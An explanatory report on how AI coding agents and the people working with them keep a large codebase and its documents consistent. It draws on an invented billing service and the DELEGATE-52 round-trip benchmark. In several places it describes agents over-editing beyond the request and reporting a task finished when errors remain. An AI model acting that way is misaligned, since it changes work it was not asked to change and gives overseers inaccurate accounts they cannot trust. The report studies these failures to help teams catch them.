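# Keeping a large document or codebase consistent while people and AI edit it over many turns

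## What has to be kept consistent, and how it gets lost

A large document or computer program is consistent when its parts agree with one another and with the decisions people have made about it. If a contract defines a term on page 2, the term has to mean the same thing on page 40. If a program gives customers 30 days to pay, the manual has to state 30 days too. Editors and programmers have always had to work to maintain this agreement, but the work changed when large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a given text, began to edit files as well as discuss them. A model can now change twenty files in a few minutes and twenty more at the next request, and there may be nobody who has read all forty.

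The artifact is the codebase, document or set of files that people and a model edit together, as it currently exists on disk. The running example in this report is an invented artifact, a company's billing service. It has 40,000 lines of code, a 30-page specification of how the service calculates and sends invoices, and a 50-page handbook that explains the invoices to customers. A developer and a product manager maintain it, mostly by asking an AI agent for changes and sometimes by editing the files themselves.

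The specification gives customers 30 days to pay. That number appears in the code that sets due dates, the reminder emails, the late-fee calculation, the tests and several paragraphs of the handbook. It is sometimes written as "30", sometimes as "thirty days" and once as "within a month". The handbook also has a worked example that depends on the number without containing it, in which an invoice dated 3 March falls due on 2 April. Changing the term to 14 days means updating all of these places.

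### From a request to an edited file

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. The usual estimate for English, given in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, is that a token is four characters or three quarters of a word, but the actual figure varies because each model splits text in its own way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a million tokens hold about 555,000 words with the splitting method the company has used since Claude Opus 4.7, compared with about 750,000 before.

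On its own, a model can only return text. To change a file it needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, context and rules. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University, uses the term for the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and maintains state. An agent is a model that works in a loop inside a harness, calling tools to read, edit and run files.

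*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose the developer of the billing service asks Codex to change the payment term from 30 days to 14. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the request. The model returns a tool call, such as a search of the project for "30". The harness runs the search, appends the results to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. The model may then call tools to open a file, make an edit and run the tests, one step at a time, until it returns a message for the developer instead of a tool call. A turn covers everything from the request to that final message and can involve hundreds of tool calls. A session is one continuous conversation, usually of many turns.

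The model keeps nothing between calls. OpenAI's *Conversation state* calls each request "independent and stateless". A conversation continues only because software puts the earlier messages, tool calls and results back into the prompt. OpenAI can store the conversation on its servers so that a developer's program sends just a reference to it. The model still has to process the earlier text, and OpenAI bills that text as input each time.

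Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, states that each new session starts with a fresh context window and without the history of previous sessions. Anything the agent needs to know about earlier work therefore has to reach it through files, including handoff files, which one session writes for the next.

### What fits in the window

The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once, including the reply it is writing. The context is the text it is given at a particular step, along with any of the reply it has already written. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of a million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for its older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the model of that name, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

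How much of the billing service fits depends on how many tokens each line of code takes. *Code to Tokens Conversion*, a guide from the software vendor 16x Prompt, gives a rule of thumb of 10 tokens a line. *Long context*, Google's guide to long prompts for its Gemini models, equates a million tokens with 50,000 lines of 80 characters, or 20 tokens a line. Real lines are often much shorter than 80 characters, so 10 is a fair working figure and 20 a cautious one. The table assumes 500 words to a page.

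| Part of the billing service | At 10 tokens a line, 0.75 words a token | At 20 tokens a line, 0.555 words a token |
|---|---|---|
| Code, 40,000 lines | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Specification, 30 pages | 20,000 | 27,000 |
| Handbook, 50 pages | 33,000 | 45,000 |
| Total | 453,000 | 872,000 |

On the working figure, all three parts take up less than half of a million-token window, while a 200,000-token window holds both documents and just over a third of the code. On the cautious figure, all three still fit into GPT-6 Astra, with 50,000 input tokens left. Those 50,000 tokens have to hold the instructions, the tool definitions, the conversation and every file the agent reopens.

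An agent seldom loads every file. In Claude Code, the model has access to all the files in a project, but it searches for the ones that look relevant and opens those. The files it doesn't open have no influence on what it writes, even though it has access to them.

Vendors differ on how much it helps to load the whole document or codebase into the model's context window. Google recommends starting with this by default, and says its models find a single fact in a long text with more than 99% accuracy. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect called context rot, and says that choosing what to include is just as important as how much space is available. Google also acknowledges in its guide that accuracy drops when a model has to find several separate facts at once, which brings its position closer to Anthropic's.

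An edit usually requires the model to find several facts at once. If the payment term affects thirty places in the billing service, and the model has an independent 99% chance of finding each one, it finds all thirty only about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). Missing just one is enough to make the handbook and the invoices inconsistent.

Part of the explanation is that these models relate every token in the context to every other, as The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* describes. The number of relationships therefore grows with the square of the length. A file of 4,000 tokens gives 16 million pairs. The full code of the billing service gives 160 billion, and the model has to pick out the few that matter for a due date. The count makes a loss of accuracy plausible, but testing is needed to show how large the loss will be for a particular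 model.

Long contexts can fail because of what they contain as well as how long they are. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) lists superfluous material and conflicting material among the causes. A context that holds the whole billing service has plenty of superfluous material. After an hour of editing, it also has some conflicting material, because it can hold two versions of the same function.

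### Three versions of one artifact

While people and an AI edit a codebase or handbook, at least three versions of it exist, and they can differ. The files on disk are the version in use, whether that is the code that sends invoices or the handbook that customers read. The model has a partial copy in its context, assembled from pieces it read at different times. Each person also has their own understanding of the work, so the developer and the product manager may already disagree before the agent has done anything.

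The copy in the context goes out of date because of how harnesses build prompts. If a harness resends the whole conversation at every call, the total text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Providers save computation by reusing work from earlier calls, but only where the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. Bolin explains that Codex therefore adds new material at the end and, where possible, leaves earlier material unchanged. If the agent opened the due-date file at nine o'clock and edited it at ten, the prompt still contains the nine o'clock text, with the edit somewhere below it.

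The model has a record of its own edits but not of edits the developer makes by hand in another window. Switching to another branch, a parallel line of versions of the project, has a similar effect, because it changes the files on disk all at once but doesn't update the conversation. Some harnesses detect such changes. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code mentions a reminder that the harness inserts when a file the model read earlier has changed on disk. The outdated text still stays in the conversation until compaction removes it, along with much else. Compaction replaces older parts of a conversation with something shorter.

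People's understanding of the files goes out of date because they read the agent's message and skip the files themselves. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes on the user's machine, but every turn ends with a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". If the product manager reads that the payment term is now 14 days everywhere, she will believe it, even if page 31 of the handbook still gives the old term.

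People also remember decisions that they never wrote down in the files. In *Everything the model forgets between sessions*, Leth (2026) describes banning a word from the interface of a food-journal app because it implied more certainty than the app could deliver. He replaced the word throughout the product and checked that none of it remained, but he did not write down the ban. A few weeks later the word reappeared in new text from a session that had no record of the decision. This is one developer's anecdote, but the mechanism is general. Removing a word leaves nothing in the files to show that it was banned, so an agent could have read every line of the app and still have broken the rule. Leth had the same problem with postponed work. After two weeks he could no longer tell an item he had deferred on purpose from one he had forgotten.

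Of the three versions, only the files remain after the session ends and people stop paying attention. A decision that exists only in a conversation or in the product manager's memory doesn't constrain the next edit.

### Errors without an error message

Four terms describe what goes wrong when the versions separate.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the billing service |
|---|---|---|
| Stale view | A copy of a file in the model's context that no longer matches the file on disk | The developer raises the late fee to 2% by hand, and the agent, working from its older copy, writes a reminder email that quotes 1%. |
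| Silent error | A wrong change, or a missing one, that raises no error message and looks like ordinary work | Due dates move to 14 days while the handbook goes on promising "within a month". |
| Drift | Gradual departure of the artifact from earlier decisions and requirements | The specification requires rounding on every invoice line, but forty turns later half the code rounds only the total. |
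| Over-editing | Changing more of the artifact than the request needs | A request to fix a typo in the refund clause produces a new clause, in which "must" has become "may". |

More than one of these terms can apply to the same event. The reminder email is a silent error caused by a stale view, and a few dozen such errors add up to drift. Leth's banned word was also a silent error, because the new text was reasonable on its own.

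A crash is usually easier to deal with. If the agent misspells a function name on turn 12, the tests stop with an error message, the harness appends the message to the prompt, and the agent corrects the spelling before the turn ends.

Suppose that on turn 12 the agent calculates the late fee on the amount including tax, although the specification requires the amount before tax. The program runs, but the fee is slightly too high, and the agent reports that the job is finished. On turn 15 the developer asks for a way to refund late fees, and the agent bases it on the existing calculation. On turn 19 it writes tests that match what the program currently does, so correcting the fee will make them fail. On turn 24 the product manager asks for a worked example in the handbook, and the agent writes one with the wrong fee. When a customer complains, the team has to correct the original calculation,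 the refund code, the tests and the handbook, as well as the invoices already sent. Because the code, tests and handbook agree with one another, the specification looks out of date.

The mistake spread through both the conversation and the files. Breunig uses the term "context poisoning" for an error that gets into the context and that the model then refers to repeatedly. Starting a new session removes the error from the conversation but not from the files, so the next session will read the wrong fee there with no sign that it is wrong.

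A silent error takes more work to repair with every later edit that copies it, whereas a crash shows people roughly where to look on the day it happens. Many silent errors are still harmless, such as a misleading comment in a file that nobody opens again. And a crash in a live billing system can cost more in an afternoon than a bad rounding rule does in a year.

Before relying on a model, a team trying to prevent this tests how much of a document the model loses over repeated edits. The team then chooses what the model reads, has it make one change without damaging the rest, updates everything that depends on the change, and looks for errors that produced no error message. Meanwhile, people keep editing the same files, conversations outgrow the context window, and sessions end. The program still has to be easy to change after all this.

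## Testing how well a model preserves a document

To measure how much a model damages a document, a tester needs to know what the document should look like after the edit. An expert can write out the correct result by hand for a single edit, but doing this for twenty edits in a row on hundreds of documents would take too long. A round-trip test avoids this work by asking the model for an edit, then for its inverse, and comparing the result with the original. A perfect editor would return the same document, so any difference in content is damage.

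Translators have long used the same method, translating a text into another language and back to see what survives. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, by Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research (2026), uses it to test models on long editing jobs. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers documents from 52 professional fields.

### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

One of the documents in DELEGATE-52 is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The forward instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and the inverse instruction is to merge these files into one ledger in date order. If the model leaves an entry out of every category file, or copies $48.50 as $45.80, the merged ledger will differ from the original.

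Each instruction goes to the model in a new session. The model that merges the files has never seen the original ledger and has no record of having split it, so it can't restore the $48.50 from memory. In VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*, Laban said the test therefore checks more than whether a model can undo its work. The models don't know whether a step is forward or backward. He added that people couldn't take such a test because nobody can make them forget the task they have just finished.

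The fresh sessions also separate editing errors from failures to keep track of the conversation, which usually occur together. In a long conversation, a model may damage a file because it has lost track of something the user said an hour earlier. DELEGATE-52 rules out this cause because each instruction is complete in itself, and damage from a previous step carries over only through the files.

After the first round trip, the test continues with another pair of instructions, applied to whatever the first pair left behind. For the ledger, one pair converts the amounts to euros and back, and another converts the file to the format of a different accounting program and back. The main experiment chains ten round trips, or 20 interactions, where an interaction is one instruction and the model's response to it. The score after k interactions is

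RS@k = sim(original document, document after k/2 round trips)

RS stands for reconstruction score, and sim measures similarity from 0 to 1, shown as a percentage in the results. RS@20 compares the document after the tenth round trip with the original, not with the version from the ninth.

The instructions have to change the existing content, because if the forward step only added a section at the end, the inverse step would only have to delete it. Some useful edits destroy information. Sorting sections alphabetically, for example, loses their original order, so the forward instruction also asks the model to record that order in a separate file, which a careful editor could use to restore it.

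### Turning a document into a score

A character-by-character comparison would give misleading scores. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg in a recipe leaves the amount the same, while changing it to 800 g alters only one character but ruins the dish. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a parser for each field, a program that converts the document into structured data. The recipe parser extracts the ingredients with their quantities and units, the steps and the tips. A second program compares the data from the two versions of the document, basing 40% of the score on ingredients, 40% on steps and 20% on tips. The order of the ingredient list doesn't affect the score.

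The researchers checked each scoring program by deleting blocks from a document. If they deleted K of its N blocks, the score could be no higher than 1 − K/N.

They also tried simpler measures, including asking GPT 5.4 to rate how closely two documents matched in meaning. The correlation between its ratings and the parser-based scores was 0.63, but it fell to 0.47 when the two documents were of similar length. Model judges tended to rate damaged documents too high because the text still looked right, so a model comparing both versions can apparently miss a silent error, just as a person reading only one can.

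Because of the weights, a score of 75% means that the document lost a quarter of the points on a scale designed to penalise changes that matter in its field, not that a quarter of its words are wrong. The paper's summary, that models "corrupt an average of 25% of document content", is therefore easy to take too literally.

### What nineteen models lost

DELEGATE-52 has 310 work environments, about six for each field. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (three to eight pages), five to ten pairs of edits, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files. The distractors share the document's topic but are irrelevant to the edits. For the ledger, they include the organisation's reimbursement policy. In the main experiment, the model receives all of this as text and writes out the changed files in full.

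The table gives the average scores of six of the 19 models. Each run was a chain of ten round trips on one document. The last column gives the share of runs in which a single round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
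| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python was the only field in which most models passed, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, passed in just 11 of the 52 fields.

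Models did modestly better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on prose. This suggests that the billing service's handbook is at greater risk than its code. The comparison is limited because the Python documents were a few pages long and the billing service has 40,000 lines.

Longer documents lost more in a separate experiment with GPT 5.4. The researchers cut five documents, each essentially a list of entries, to sizes between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens and ran the same edits on every version, without distractors. After 20 interactions, the shortest versions scored 91.4% and the longest 59.9%. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. The billing specification, at 20,000 tokens or more, is at least twice as long as the longest version they tested.

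Distractor files do more harm over time. After one round trip, GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% with distractors and 94.7% without them. After ten, it scored 71.5% with them and 77.8% without. GPT 4.1 scored higher with distractors after one round trip, but almost three points lower with them after ten. A team that measured only one edit would conclude that irrelevant files in the context are harmless.

The researchers extended the test to 100 interactions for four models. GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9% after 20 interactions to 58.7% after 100. The losses slowed but didn't stop, even though by then the model was repeating edits it had already made many times.

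Anyone checking the result benefits from knowing whether points were lost to deletion or corruption. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting the elements in each document, such as ledger entries or recipe steps, before and after editing. They counted missing elements as deletion and the rest of the lost score as corruption. If a ledger of 200 entries comes back with 190 and a score of 80%, deletion accounts for 5 of the 20 lost points, and the other 15 come from entries that are present but wrong.

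Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. People can spot a deletion because the document gets shorter, whereas a changed amount leaves the ledger looking complete. The count can miss deletions, because if a model drops one entry and invents another, the total stays the same and the whole loss counts as corruption. Even so, most of the loss from the better models was corruption, which is harder to see.

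Image editors did far worse than text models, though their scores use a different similarity scale. After 20 interactions on six photographs, the best of nine image editors scored 30%. *Déjà-VAE* (2026), a paper on more consistent image editing, used a similar chain of edits and reversals on 120 images. After ten rounds, the unmodified FLUX.2 editor's images had an average structural similarity of 0.63 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Screenshots in a handbook therefore need a separate test from the text.

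### Why one round trip is a poor forecast

GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip and 71.5% after ten. The first score alone was not enough to predict the later one, because the round trips did not all remove the same share of what was left. If they had, the score after ten would have been 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%. The first round trip removed 5.7% of the score, while the tenth removed less than 1% of what remained.

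The slowdown is partly a result of the test's design, because most environments have fewer than ten pairs of edits and the later round trips reuse earlier ones. When the researchers ran a single pair ten times in a row on a smaller set of documents, GPT 5.4 kept 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when the pairs varied, so new kinds of edit cause most of the loss. Laban and colleagues expect that ten different pairs would have produced larger losses than they report.

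Differences between documents also slow the average's decline, because the fragile documents have less left to lose after each round trip. Suppose half the documents survive every round trip intact and the other half lose 11.4% of what remains each time. The average after one round trip is again 94.3%. After ten, the fragile half is down to about 30% and the average is 65%, compared with 56% if every document lost 5.7% each time.

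Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures caused about 81% of GPT 5.4's total score loss, and between 81% and 97% for every model tested. Nearly 14% of GPT 5.4's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, and 55% had at least one by the tenth.

GPT 5.4 lost an average of about 26 points per run to critical failures and about 6 to smaller drops. (These add up to more than the net loss because scores sometimes recovered a little.) Only 55% of runs had a critical failure, and those runs lost an average of about 48 points to such failures. Few documents therefore scored close to the 71.5% average. Many came back nearly whole, and others lost half their score, often in one or two steps.

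A single round trip on a single document would have shown no critical failure about 86% of the time. It is also little help in choosing a model. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip, at 91.5% and 91.1%. From those scores, the constant-loss formula predicts about 41% and 39% after ten. GPT 5 ended at 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 at 64.1%, so the predictions were too low by 7 and 25 points and ranked the two models in the wrong order.

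### How far the results apply to ordinary work

Someone who asks for small corrections should expect less damage per request than the headline figures from DELEGATE-52 imply, though those figures can't show how much less. The edits in DELEGATE-52 often reorganise the whole document, and splitting a ledger into category files is a much larger request than changing a payment term from 30 days to 14. Laban and colleagues found that splitting, merging and classifying were harder for GPT 5.2 than local changes to text. Each round trip also contains two edits, so if both do equal damage, GPT 5.4's first-trip score of 94.3% corresponds to about 97.1% per edit (the square root of 0.943).

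Testing only reversible edits excludes many real ones. Nobody can restore a chapter from its summary, and "make this section friendlier" has no exact inverse. A model could also score 100% by ignoring both the edit and its reversal and returning the document unchanged. To check whether this happened, the researchers had GPT 5.4 review 12,409 steps. Models attempted all or part of the instruction in about 94% of them. In 16.7% they did only part of the edit, which is usually easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

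Nobody corrects the model during the test, whereas a developer who noticed a missing ledger entry would restore it before the next request. Catching errors early would stop them from compounding, but reviewers have to notice them first, and the better models' errors are mostly altered content rather than missing content. Mistaken corrections can also do damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents by telling them that correct work was wrong. Even after agents had made full use of the available evidence, the damage rate was about 8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15% for Hy3. Human review probably reduces the loss in DELEGATE-52's setting, but how much depends on the reviewer.

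The sharpest dispute is about testing models with tools. Laban and colleagues repeated the test with four OpenAI models in a simple harness that let them read, write and delete files and run Python programs. All four scored lower with tools, by six points on average. GPT 5.4 scored 71.5% without them and 68.3% with them. In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the developer Simon Willison objected that a model which reads a file and writes it out again is "just round-tripping with an extra step". The harness lacked a tool that many coding agents have, for replacing one passage and leaving the rest alone.

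The objection is fair, and the paper describes the harness as basic. But the models could have written programs to move the text without retyping it, and GPT 5.4 relied on code alone for only 45% of its edits. Laban told VentureBeat that models can't yet write reliable programs on the fly for so many kinds of file, and that they rewrite whole files when that fails. He recommends narrow tools for one format, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger.

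Better tools may not help with every edit, either. Another Hacker News commenter reported that when Claude Code splits a large source file into smaller ones, it tends to retype long passages from memory, where a person would cut and paste. That is one user's experience, but it involves the same operation as the ledger example, in a harness people use for real work.

In May 2026 the researchers responded to the debate in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They put the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, and below 1% on average for Python. They described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and cautioned against treating their harness as representative of production systems, which can limit the damage through verification and specialised tools. They also said they had not measured whether users got what they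 wanted. The note doesn't withdraw any result, and it gives no figures for how much of the loss a production system would prevent.

The 25% loss is best read as a measurement of early 2026 models under hard conditions, and current models probably lose less. Scores had been rising fast. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o kept 14.7% after 20 interactions, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, kept 71.5%. Laban expected models to reach the top of the scale soon if that continued. However, as of December 2026 there appear to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for models released since the paper came out in April, and no independent replication. *RevGuard* (2026), a November paper on safer document editing, still cites the original study for the claim that documents degrade over long workflows.

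*When Models Edit Too Much* (September 2026), a study of code repair, found that all the major models still over-edit, including the newer Claude Opus 4.7. An explicit instruction in the prompt reduced over-editing in all 50 settings tested. The study looked only at single repairs, so it doesn't show what happens to a document after twenty of them.

### Running the test on your own document

A team can use the same method to test how well a model preserves the team's own files. According to Laban, the team needs a set of reversible edits that resemble its work, a parser for its documents and a function that compares two parsed versions. It may not have to write the parser from scratch, since Laban's group reused existing parsing software for 30 of the 52 fields.

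For the billing specification, the parser could extract every numbered clause, defined term, amount, time limit and cross-reference. The team tests the scoring before it tests any model. An untouched copy should score 100%. A copy with one clause in ten removed should score no more than 90%, and changing "30 days" to "80 days" should lower the score noticeably. The team could also try changing "must" to "may", which a parser that extracts only numbers and headings will miss.

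The edits should include the kinds of change the team expects to request. One pair could split the specification into a file for each stage of billing, then merge the files using a list of their original order. Another could turn the table of late fees into prose and back. The instructions shouldn't mention that an inverse will follow, and each should go to a new session of the model and harness the team uses. The team should also check the result of each forward edit. If the model was asked for six files and produced one, a perfect score at the end doesn't show that it can preserve the document through a split.

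Ten round trips with varied edits will reveal more than a single round trip. Scoring the document after each trip, not just at the end, shows which pair of edits to inspect when the score drops suddenly. The team also needs enough runs to see rare failures. If 13.9% of first round trips end in a critical failure, as with GPT 5.4, then 20 independent runs of one round trip each have about a 95% chance of showing at least one (1 − 0.861²⁰), compared with 36% for three runs.

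The pass mark depends on the document. Laban and colleagues' threshold of 98% may suit a recipe collection, but in a billing specification the missing 2% could be the payment term. The team can require an exact match for clauses like that and use the overall score for the rest.

A pass applies to the tested model and harness, to documents of similar type and length, and to the kinds of edit in the test. It covers only what the parser extracts. It doesn't show that a forward edit was right, because an error doesn't affect the score if the inverse step happens to reverse it. It also doesn't show how the model will behave late in a long conversation, since every step began in a new session. Nor does it show that the model will update related documents. A model can return the specification perfectly after ten round trips and still leave "within a month" in the handbook when someone asks for a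 14-day payment term.

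## Choosing what the model reads of a large artifact

An agent can correct "within a month" in the billing handbook only if the sentence containing it is in the agent's context. So at the start of each turn, someone or something has to choose which parts of the artifact the model will read. The developer can load everything or pick files by hand. The harness can supply passages that resemble the request, or a map of the whole project. The agent can also search for the relevant parts itself.

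Suppose the developer picks 12 files of 400 lines each. At 10 tokens a line, they come to 48,000 tokens, compared with 400,000 for all the code. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so a single reading costs $0.38 for the 12 files and $3.20 for all the code. But the harness sends the text again with every call, and a turn can easily take 30 calls. Providers charge less for text they have already processed, a tenth of the normal price according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026). With that discount on the later calls, the turn costs about $1.50 with the 12 files and $12.50 with all the code, before the agent reads or writes anything else.

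### Five ways to choose

To build an index for retrieval by embedding similarity, a program cuts the files into passages, and a small model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a parser extracts each complete function from the code as a passage. The harness converts the request into an embedding in the same way and supplies the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. It usually supplies a fixed number of passages, such as 20, regardless of how many are relevant.

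An agent that does its own searching typically uses grep, a program that lists every line containing a given text. The agent reads the matching lines, opens some of the files and searches again with better terms. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of the source code of 13 coding agents, lists eight that work this way and only one that gives the model embedding search as a tool.

Some agents can also search by symbol, meaning the name of a function, class or variable. This requires a code graph, an index of where the program defines each symbol and what uses it. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes one such tool, CodeGraph. For a given function, CodeGraph returns its callers and everything that depends on it. The tool can also list the tests that cover a file, and it updates its index whenever the agent edits something.

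A repository map lists a project's files and the signatures of their functions, which give each function's name, inputs and output without the code inside. The coding agent Aider chooses what to put in its map with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them, so a file that many others refer to ranks high.

The table compares the five methods for the billing service. The number of passages and the size of the map are assumptions.

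| Method | Tokens | Typical miss | How the miss shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load everything | 400,000 for the code | A passage that is in the context but that the model overlooks | One old value survives among many new ones |
| Files picked by a person | 48,000 for 12 files | A file the person forgot | The agent writes a function that already exists elsewhere |
| Embedding similarity | 8,000 for 20 passages of 40 lines | A relevant passage ranked 21st | The edit fits the excerpt but contradicts the rest of its file |
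| Search by the agent | 4,000 for each file opened, plus the matching lines | A place that uses different words | The agent updates every "30 days" and no "thirty days" |
| Repository map | 30,000 for 1,500 signatures of 20 tokens | Anything inside a function | The agent calls the right function but guesses wrongly what it does |

All of these misses can go unnoticed, because a search that finds nine of ten relevant places looks the same to the agent as one that finds all ten.

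### What a search for one word leaves out

If the agent searches the billing service for "30", it will find the code that sets due dates, along with 30-second timeouts and 30-pixel page margins. It will miss "thirty days", "within a month" and the handbook's worked example, which gives only two dates.

Searching for "thirty" and "month" finds two of these. The worked example contains no word for the payment term, so the agent would have to search for something like "due" and read a long list of results. An embedding search for "how long customers have to pay" would probably rank "within a month" high, because it doesn't depend on exact wording, but the example's pair of dates is less similar to the request. A code graph doesn't help with the handbook, since it only records links between pieces of code.

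The whole handbook is about 33,000 tokens, fewer than the 12 code files. For a change like this one, it makes sense to load the handbook in full and search only the code.

Dependencies in code can have the same problem. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a timeout in a settings file that affects a database connection pool, a circuit breaker (which cuts off a failing service) and a load balancer, each in a different module. An engineer would find where the program reads the setting and follow the value from there. An agent that relies on text search needs another search to find each link, and it may stop before it has found them all.

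### Comparing search, indexes and graphs

Text search has nevertheless proved hard to beat. Lin and colleagues compared two agents on 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. Codex used text search, while LocAgent navigated a code graph. Each agent had to name the functions that needed changing. Codex's first five answers included all of them in 83.2% of tasks, compared with 59.5% for LocAgent.

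The researchers then added the graph's information to the text that Codex was already searching, as comments above each function listing what it calls and what calls it. The score rose to 85.4%, and Codex used about 10% more input tokens. In an earlier trial on 20 tasks, the agent had a separate call-graph tool but mostly kept using text search. A team that installs such a tool should check that the agent uses it.

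In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested an index that combines embeddings, keywords and a call graph. They ran their company's coding agent, SuperCoder, on 91 programming tasks with and without the index, and compared it with OpenCode, another agent, which uses text search. All three setups used Claude Opus 4.7 and attempted each task three times. In the table, "right files" are the files changed in the project's own solution.

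| Measure | SuperCoder with index | SuperCoder without index | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| At least one right file among the first five reached | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Average share of the right files among the first five | 61% | 33% | 60% |
| Cost per solved task | $2.30 | $2.84 | $2.92 |

The index clearly helped SuperCoder, but SuperCoder's lead over OpenCode in tasks solved could be due to chance (p = 0.087). SuperCoder did worse than OpenCode without its index, so part of the index's apparent benefit may reflect the harm of removing a tool that the rest of the harness was built around. For keeping an artifact consistent, finding all the right files matters more than finding one of them, and the index and plain text search performed almost equally on that measure.

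The index helped most with changes that spanned three or more files. The agent reached at least one correct file early in 91% of these tasks with the index and 45% without it. Bhola and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because there were only 27 such tasks. They also tried Aider in a preliminary round but dropped it because it rebuilds its prompt every turn and so loses the discount on repeated text.

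Embedding search on its own has done poorly on code. *CodeGrep* (2026) compared a model trained to search code with an embedding index and with BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by the keywords they share with a query. The trained model produced a high-quality set of results for 43% of tasks, while the embedding index and BM25 each did so for 7%. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which text search matched or beat embedding retrieval inside agents, but that comparison used records of conversations, so it is weak evidence about code.

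For the billing code, the evidence favours letting the agent search by text, and adding an index or graph if many changes cross file boundaries. It doesn't establish how to search a long specification, because it comes from tests of fixing bugs and answering questions about programs, and a specification has no call graph.

### How accuracy falls as the context grows

Even a team that can pay for the full 400,000 tokens has reason to select what the model reads. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) is the best-known evidence that models don't use every token equally well. Chroma, which makes a database for embedding search, tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. The Decoder reported that models also did worse with a full conversation history than with only the relevant parts.

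*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that five models became less accurate at mathematics, question answering and coding as the input got longer, even when they could retrieve the relevant information perfectly. So even if a model correctly quotes the payment clause before editing it, the edit may be worse than it would be in a short context.

Results for 2026 models come mainly from two tests. MRCR v2 hides several near-identical requests in a long conversation, such as eight for a poem on the same subject, and the model must reproduce the answer to one of them. GraphWalks fills the context with a list of links between points, and the model must find, for example, which points lie a certain number of steps from a given one. This task is close to tracing which code depends on a changed function. allthings.how and agentpedia.codes republish these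 results from Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes with new models.

| Model | Test | Score at 256,000 tokens | Score at 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MRCR v2, eight requests | 91.9 | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | MRCR v2, eight requests | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, several steps | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, several steps | 91.1 | 79.4 |

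Every model lost at least 11 points between the two lengths. Opus 4.7 was better at programming than its predecessor but scored far lower on MRCR v2, so a team can't assume an upgrade will handle long contexts better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, fell from 77% at 128,000 tokens to 26.3% at a million, according to Research & Development World.

How much text a model can handle depends heavily on the task. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens on the GraphWalks task of finding only the points that link directly to a given one. A model with that score should find the direct callers of a function in a very long context, but it is more likely to miss code that depends on the function through three others.

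Many programmers use a much lower limit. *Don't trust large context windows* (Garrit, 2026) puts the end of the "smart zone" at around 100,000 tokens, whatever the advertised window. This is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, and Opus 4.6's score of 91.9 at 256,000 tokens is evidence against a sharp cutoff at 100,000, at least for that model and test. The lower limit is still a reasonable precaution for a team that hasn't tested its own model.

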